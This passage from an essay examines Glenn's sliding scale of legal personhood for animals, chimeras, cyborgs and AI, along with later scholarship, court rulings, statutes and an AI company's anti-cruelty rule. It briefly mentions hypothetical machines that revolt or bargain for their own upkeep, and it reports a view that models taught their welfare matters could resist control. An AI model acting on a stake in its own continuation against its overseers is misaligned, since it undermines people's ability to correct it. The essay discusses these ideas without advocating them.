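In the third case, a secret branch of government builds cyborg soldiers, mostly from machinery, with donated human brain tissue. They can communicate and make rational decisions. When they become outdated, the government sets them to cleaning up toxic waste. Some ask for freedom, others revolt, and the government treats them all as property and tries to destroy them. The continuum would allow a court to give them both rights and responsibilities, and Glenn suggests that their makers could also be liable, as parents sometimes are for their children. Existing law can hold people liable for dangerous products and animals, so the continuum would add the soldiers' own rights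 and duties. Glenn bases these on their ability to reason and does not consider whether they can feel pain.

### Two measures on one scale

The three cases show a flaw in the scale. Inability to suffer defines its lower end, but reason defines its upper end and the balancing test. A single scale works only if the capacity to suffer and the capacity to reason increase together, as they usually do from a stone to a dog to an adult human.

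The comparison below, which is not from her thesis, applies her two measures to other beings. One is a language-model agent of 2026, a program that can plan and carry out long tasks, explain its choices and converse on almost any subject. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether it can suffer.

| Being | Place by ability to suffer | Place by reason, autonomy and communication |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn infant | Well above property | Close to property |
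| Talking chimpanzee | Well above property | In the middle, with a young child |
| Language-model agent | Property, unless it can suffer | Above both of the others |

If a court followed the balancing test, the agent would have more rights than the chimpanzee, and the chimpanzee more than the infant. If it used suffering as the criterion, the infant and the chimpanzee would rank together and the agent would probably be property. Glenn gives no rule for choosing between these results. In a footnote to her thesis, she reports a suggestion from her sister, the computer scientist Jeanann Boyce, that a disembodied artificial intelligence on the internet might occupy the top of the scale.

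One repair would be to base different rights on each measure. Beings that can suffer would have a right not to be tortured or confined, and beings that can reason would have positive rights and duties. The infant and the chimpanzee would then have the same basic protection, and a machine that reasoned without feeling could own property or bear liability without having a right against pain. Corporations would fit this scheme too. But there would no longer be a single continuum on which to place every being.

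### The danger to people already protected

Glenn sees that flexible status could harm humans. A court might use it to strip rights from weak or disabled people or to justify racism, and she cites *Dred Scott* as an example. The danger is greater than her brief warning suggests, because a judge who shared Chief Justice Taney's belief that Black people were inferior could have applied her balancing test sincerely and reached the same result.

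Glenn proposes a statute with language like that of Annas, Fishman or the United Nations' World Charter for Nature. The Charter, a 1982 General Assembly resolution, declares that every form of life warrants respect regardless of its worth to humans. That is too broad to decide a case, since bacteria are alive too, and it may not cover machines. Annas's draft treaty leaves "human" undefined, as Glenn herself had objected. Fishman's text would protect the infant and the disabled adult, but on the basis of their human parentage. Glenn therefore has to rely on ancestry to protect them from a scale that measures abilities.

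### Her revisions of 2007 and 2018

In December 2007, Glenn gave a lecture that was published the next year as *The Tao of Personhood* (MacDonald-Glenn, 2008). She compares reason and the ability to feel to yin and yang, the complementary opposites of Chinese philosophy. She observes that people who favour personhood for AI have relied on Kant's idea of reason, and warns them not to forget pleasure and pain. She wants a middle way between reason and feeling, but doesn't say how much weight each should have.

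In the lecture, MacDonald-Glenn also changes Fishman's definition of a human being to cover "any entity" with one or more of the higher faculties, rather than only altered animals. The new wording includes machines, but it is far too broad. Since one faculty is enough, and the ability to reason is one of them, many programs of 2026 would count as human beings. She also narrows the other half of the definition to viable offspring, because American law then drew its line for fetuses at viability.

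Glenn made the larger revision eleven years later in *What Is a Person?* (2018), which describes the upper end of the scale as "rational autonomous yet sentient beings". A machine that reasons but feels nothing can no longer reach the top, which removes the worst result in the table. It is still unclear where such a machine belongs, or why an infant should rank below a talking chimpanzee.

Glenn now has better evidence that animals feel. She cites a group of neuroscientists who declared at Cambridge in 2012 that all mammals and birds, and some other animals such as octopuses, have the brain structures and chemistry that generate consciousness. She takes this to mean that animals experience consciousness the same way humans do, which is more than the neuroscientists claimed. Evidence from brains is also little help in judging computers, which don't have brains.

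She now calls the threat to weak and disabled people the "dark side" of the continuum. She proposes that the law set a baseline of moral and legal status that can expand to include more beings but can never diminish. This is an improvement, because a court could no longer use the scale to take away basic rights, but it does not secure equality above the baseline. Her diagram of the continuum lists "cognitively impaired" people separately from full personhood. She says she does not mean to advocate a particular status for anyone, but the entry shows how easily the model ranks human beings.

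Glenn also offers two alternatives. One is a pyramid that rises from the earth and its plants and animals to humanity, and then, with question marks, to sentient chimeras and sentient AI. She means it to show how living things depend on one another, but it may alarm people who fear that humans will lose status. The other, "extended personhood", draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can include tools outside the body. If so, the law might treat someone's prosthesis or phone as part of that person. This could protect existing persons more widely, but it does not help a court recognise new ones.

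### Rights by group

Raffael Fasel, a legal scholar at Cambridge, opposes ranking individuals by their abilities. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel (2025) argues that people have good reason to fear that rights for AI could erode human rights. He blames the common approach of basing an AI's entitlements on its individual characteristics. Fasel (2026) explains the problem in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*. If rights depend on capacities, he argues, then beings with greater capacities must have more and stronger rights, and humans with fewer capacities are no longer equal to everyone else. This objection applies to Glenn's balancing test, which also ties rights to capacities.

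Fasel would give animals rights according to their species, and robots rights according to their "quasi-species". In an earlier talk on robot rights, Fasel (2023) defined a quasi-species as a group that can't be subdivided further, whose members have no biological species but resemble one another more than they resemble members of other groups. Every infant would have human rights because it is human. If there were a kind of chimpanzee that could talk, a member that never learned to talk would have the same rights as the others. Rivard's rule about the average member of a species works similarly.

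Somebody must still decide which groups deserve rights, which is hard to do without considering what their members can do or feel. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues in *In Defence of Sentient Rights* that Fasel says too little about what makes a species deserving. Because Fasel also lets practical politics count, Cochrane fears that chimpanzees would gain rights while chickens stayed in factory farms. Fasel answers in *More Equal Than Others* that octopuses, which are very unlike humans, would do well under his approach. He admits that some arbitrariness would remain and claims only to reduce it.

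Cochrane would give equal standing to every being that can have good or bad experiences. He says sentience may vary in richness, but a being either is sentient or is not. Fasel doubts that sentience has a clear threshold, and points out that some people with permanent brain damage are not sentient. Under Cochrane's approach, the infant and the talking chimpanzee would have equal standing, but not necessarily the same rights, because their interests differ.

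Phillips (2025), in *Escaping Species Hierarchy*, objects that Fasel's approach still ranks species. Fasel replies that different rights do not always imply a higher or lower rank. A society might give a right to family life to chickens but not to tigers, and the tigers would lose nothing because they are solitary. His reply is also a good reason to doubt Glenn's scale, on which every difference in rights is a difference in position.

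Neither Cochrane's approach nor Fasel's settles the status of a language-model agent. Cochrane's depends on whether the agent can feel, and Fasel's on which group it belongs to. Fasel concentrates on robots, and his definition suits them better than software. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once with different instructions and tools, and it is unclear whether they are members of a quasi-species or a single individual.

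## What later writers, courts and legislatures did

Later writers on the rights of machines often reached conclusions close to Glenn's, but there is little sign that they drew on her work. Courts and lawmakers have mostly kept the division between persons and property that she wanted to replace, and several American states have ruled out personhood for AI.

### A small place in the literature

A short 2010 bioethics article lists Glenn's paper among its references. Glenn wrote or co-wrote three of the ten works listed, so the reference is weak evidence that she influenced anyone else.

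Two 2011 works on Glenn's subject do not cite her. McClellan (2011), in *Out of the Chinese Room, Into the Courtroom*, discusses how a conscious computer might pass from property to person. Her 96 notes include citations to Steven Wise, on whom Glenn also relied. Calverley (2011), in *Analytic Functionalism as a Foundation for the Contention that a Non-Biological Machine*, cites Rivard's comment on transgenic species and Solum's 1992 article on AI.

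A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the historical argument is older than Glenn's thesis, so later writers could have found it elsewhere. According to Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), in 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig compared future AI with slaves, children and dangerous animals. He thought an intelligent machine might gradually gain a more human legal character, as slaves had. Two years later the attorney Marshal Willick added comparisons with corporations, fetuses and the dead.

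Harris also searched the text of 270 publications on the moral standing of artificial entities for the names of earlier writers. Solum's name appeared in 27, Calverley's in 23, Lehman-Wilzig's in 7 and Willick's in 4. These counts are rough because nobody checked that each match referred to the right person. Harris's table of legal writers has no entry for Glenn, so it doesn't show how often people cited her.

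Harris suggests that Solum did better than his predecessors partly because he was a law professor writing in a mainstream law review. Glenn's paper appeared in an online journal that had also published Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both were prominent transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits, and Harris found that neither cited the early legal writers on robots. Fewer people in law schools may have read Glenn's paper because it appeared in that journal.

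David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, two philosophers who write on robot rights, came up much more often than Solum, in 73 and 65 publications respectively. Both reject the idea that a being's standing depends on its capacities. Coeckelbergh would give social robots some moral consideration because of how people experience them when interacting with them. Glenn's balancing test also relies on appearances, but she uses them as evidence of reason or autonomy, whereas Coeckelbergh bases moral consideration on the relationship itself.

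### Other routes to similar conclusions

In *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), the law professor F. Patrick Hubbard considers machines, corporations, modified humans and modified animals, nearly the same range of beings as Glenn. He imagines a university computer system that declares itself a person and offers 70 per cent of its capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. He would grant it ownership of itself if it was capable of complex thought and communication, had a sense of itself and a concern to carry out its own plan of life, and could live in a community with others.

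Hubbard sets a single threshold for personhood but treats voting and other political rights as a separate question. A machine that fell just short of the threshold would remain property. Glenn's talking chimpanzees probably would too, since a creature with the language of a small child may have no plan for its life, however much it suffers.

Hubbard writes that the question of what to do when an artefact asks to be treated as a person "has never received detailed jurisprudential analysis", although Solum had published a long article on legal personhood for AI nineteen years earlier. Harris found that researchers in the field often seemed unaware of one another's work.

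Calverley, a lawyer, used the philosophy of mind to argue that a machine could be a person. He is a functionalist, meaning he thinks a mental state such as pain is defined by its causes and effects, not by the material it occurs in, so a machine could have such states. He argues that if an android showed autonomy and acted on beliefs and desires, there would be no principled reason to deny that it was a person under the Fourteenth Amendment. He sets a lower threshold for moral rights, which an android could meet by being about as complex as an animal.

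Separate tests for legal and moral standing avoid some of the problems with Glenn's single scale. But the argument depends on functionalism, and someone who thinks that feeling requires living tissue will reject both tests. Calverley quotes one such sceptic, the philosopher Herbert Feigl, who doubted in 1958 that a robot could even behave much like a human unless it was made of the proteins in a nervous system. Today's language models show that he was wrong about a good deal of human behaviour, but they don't settle whether he was wrong about feeling.

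McClellan, a law student when she wrote, asks which existing legal person a conscious computer most resembles. She rejects ships because American courts now recognise that a suit against a ship is about the interests of the people with a claim to it. She also rejects corporations, because they are collections of human beings, and animals, because they are property and treating computers like them "would be no victory for the computers". That leaves human beings, so she goes through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to see which rights a computer could use.

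She puts life and liberty first, including freedom from unpaid servitude and from experiments that amount to torture. She expects people to resist giving computers votes, wages or places in schools. The resulting order closely resembles Glenn's continuum, with negative rights before positive ones, but a computer's progress along it depends more on public opinion than on its abilities.

McClellan also proposed testing a computer by asking it about ethical dilemmas, because she thought it almost impossible to program a machine to answer every one sensibly. This test works less well now, because a language model in 2026 can discuss most dilemmas fluently, whether or not it is conscious.

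Glenn's notes on corporations contain a better warning. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court protected corporate spending on elections, and a poll found that 68 per cent of Americans disapproved. People who create a new kind of legal person cannot be sure what rights courts will later recognize for it, so Glenn may be optimistic in hoping to grant a being only one or two rights.

Jaynes (2019), in *Legal personhood for artificial intelligence*, considers consciousness too capricious a standard for minds unlike ours. He assumes that countries will one day make AIs citizens, as Saudi Arabia announced it had done with the robot Sophia in 2017, and lists what such citizens would need, including electricity, cooling and shelter. But needing electricity doesn't show that an AI is owed it for its own sake, since a refrigerator needs electricity too.

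A more useful part of his article is a test that he takes from the law professor Christopher Stone, who proposed legal rights for trees and rivers in 1972. On Stone's account, something holds legal rights if four conditions are met:

- A public authority will review actions that may infringe its rights.
- It can bring legal actions, if necessary through a guardian.
- The court takes injury to it into account.
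- Any remedy benefits it.

Stone's test leaves open who deserves rights, but it is a good way to find out who has them.

In *Rights for Robots*, Gellers also starts from the law on animals and nature. He asks what kinds of personhood a nonhuman entity might be eligible for, and applies his answer to robot pets and sex robots. According to Harris, Gellers thinks machines might gain rights only through ecocentrism, the branch of environmental ethics that values whole ecosystems and not just living things. This approach could protect things that Glenn puts at the bottom of her scale because they cannot suffer.

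### Glenn's remarks in 2017

By 2017 Glenn was teaching at California State University, Monterey Bay. Hot Air's *When will robots deserve human rights?* (2017) quotes her telling the technology site Gizmodo that the law already treated some non-humans as having rights. Her examples were American corporations and New Zealand's recognition of animals as sentient. The article presents these as precedents that could lead to rights for AI.

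New Zealand is an awkward example for Glenn, because a sheep should rank well above a river on her continuum. The country wrote animal sentience into its welfare law in 2015, but a sheep there is still property. In March 2017 its parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with Māori. The river has guardians who can act for it in court, so it passes Stone's test.

### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

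Glenn expected that courts and legislatures would have to decide where new beings belong on the continuum. The cases that reached American courts instead concerned ordinary chimpanzees and elephants. In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which Wise had founded, began asking New York judges for writs of habeas corpus, the remedy that had freed James Somerset, on behalf of captive chimpanzees.

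The first claim was for a chimpanzee called Tommy. An appeal court rejected it in December 2014 because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Infants cannot either, but the judges replied that human beings collectively can. They therefore based an individual's legal status on the abilities of its group, much as Rivard and Fasel would.

*Nonhuman Rights Project v. Stanley* (2015) concerned Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees whom researchers at Stony Brook University were using to study movement. Justice Barbara Jaffe wrote that the law's division of the world into persons and things is "all-or-nothing". She refused the claim because a higher court's ruling on Tommy, another chimpanzee, bound her, though she thought such efforts might succeed some day. Glenn wanted to spare judges the choice between person and thing, but a trial judge could not have adopted her continuum against that ruling.

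Judge Eugene Fahey of New York's highest court came close to Glenn's view in 2018, when the court declined to hear another appeal about Tommy. He agreed with the result but was uneasy about it, and wrote that although a chimpanzee might not be a person, "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing".

In June 2022, the same court ruled by five votes to two against Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Happy had recognised herself in a mirror, which some scientists take as a sign of self-awareness. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and feared the consequences for farming, pets and medical research. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson relied on the history of the writ, including its use for enslaved people, as Glenn had. Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar claim for five elephants in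 January 2025.

These rulings count against Glenn's forecast, since the judges did not rank the animals by their abilities. In Happy's case, plentiful evidence of ability made no difference. In 2016, however, a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, declared a chimpanzee called Cecilia a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary. Glenn's intermediate status is therefore workable, but American judges have not been willing to adopt it.

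In 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service classified captive chimpanzees as endangered, which restricted harmful experiments on them, and the National Institutes of Health decided to retire its remaining research chimpanzees. These decisions gave the animals much of the protection that Glenn hoped a court would provide through a right to bodily integrity. The protection is less secure than a right, because an agency can reverse its own decisions and the animals cannot sue.

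### Patents and hybrids

In December 2002, nine months after Glenn submitted her thesis, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on the Harvard mouse, which scientists had genetically altered to make it prone to cancer. The judges held, by five votes to four, that a mouse was not an "invention" under the Patent Act. Justice Michel Bastarache reasoned that if the Act's words covered a chimpanzee, they would also cover a human being, and he left it to Parliament to draw the line.

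The ruling did not change the mouse's legal status as property. In *Monsanto v. Schmeiser* (2004), the same court upheld a patent on modified plant genes and cells and ruled that a farmer had infringed it by growing the plants. An inventor could therefore control much of what happened to an organism without patenting the whole organism.

In 2004 the US Congress barred the patent office from spending money on patents for human organisms, and in 2011 it made the ban permanent. Neither statute defines "human organism", so the gap that Glenn found in American law in 2002 remains.

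Some legislatures preferred Annas's solution, which was to prevent the creation of beings whose legal status would be in doubt. Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 made it a crime to put animal cells into a human embryo, and Arizona banned several kinds of human–animal hybrid in 2010. Such laws help explain why no court has yet had to rule on a creature like Glenn's talking chimpanzees.

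### Lawmakers and AI

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons", in order to settle who pays when a robot causes harm. *Tool or Colleague?* reports that hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the idea. The philosopher Luciano Floridi objected that Roman law had made owners liable for damage by their slaves, and that giving robots legal personality would relieve the people who ought to control them of responsibility. By October 2020 the Parliament was saying that legal personality for AI would not be appropriate.

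At least three American states have ruled it out by statute:

| State | Year | What the statute does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes the same categories from the legal definition of "person" |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water and other non-human things |

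A more detailed bill, introduced in Ohio in September 2025, proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying, and keep people and companies liable for the harm AI systems cause. The liability rule would address Chesterman's worry that manufacturers could avoid liability by shifting it to their machines. The declaration about sentience is odder, because a legislature can decide what rights a machine has but not whether it feels anything.

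Glenn was right that lawmakers would have to take a position on AI. But they did so before any AI had a serious claim to personhood, and they excluded AI outright instead of adopting a scale of legal status. Under Utah's statute, a court would have to reject a personhood claim by her talking chimpanzees, regardless of their arguments. Her cyborg soldiers would be harder to classify, because a machine with living human brain tissue is not obviously an AI or an inanimate object. A state also cannot decide who is a person under the federal Constitution, so the question could still reach the Supreme Court.

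Federal courts have dealt with AI by interpreting particular statutes. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler wanted a patent that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court refused because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court read to mean a human being. The court said it did not need to consider what rights AI systems might have. Another appeals court held in 2025 that copyright law requires a human author. Neither court had to weigh how rational or autonomous the system was, as Glenn's balancing test would have required.

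### A company's rule against cruelty

The nearest thing to a protection for AI has come from a company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it would forbid users to treat them with sustained and needless cruelty, and the rule took effect on 12 November. Business Standard (October 2026), in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*, reported that the rule covers only extreme cases and leaves users free to lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

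Glenn gave freedom from torture as an example of a right for quasi-persons, so the rule resembles her proposal in content. But it gives the models no legal rights. It fails Stone's test because a model cannot bring a claim, no court would consider an injury to it, and no remedy would go to it. Anthropic can also withdraw the rule at any time.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks even this kind of concern is a mistake. He argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, December 2026). This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they teach their models, but it is a weaker objection to a rule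 against cruelty by users. A company could forbid cruelty without training its models to care about their own welfare, although a model trained on public text may still learn of the rule.
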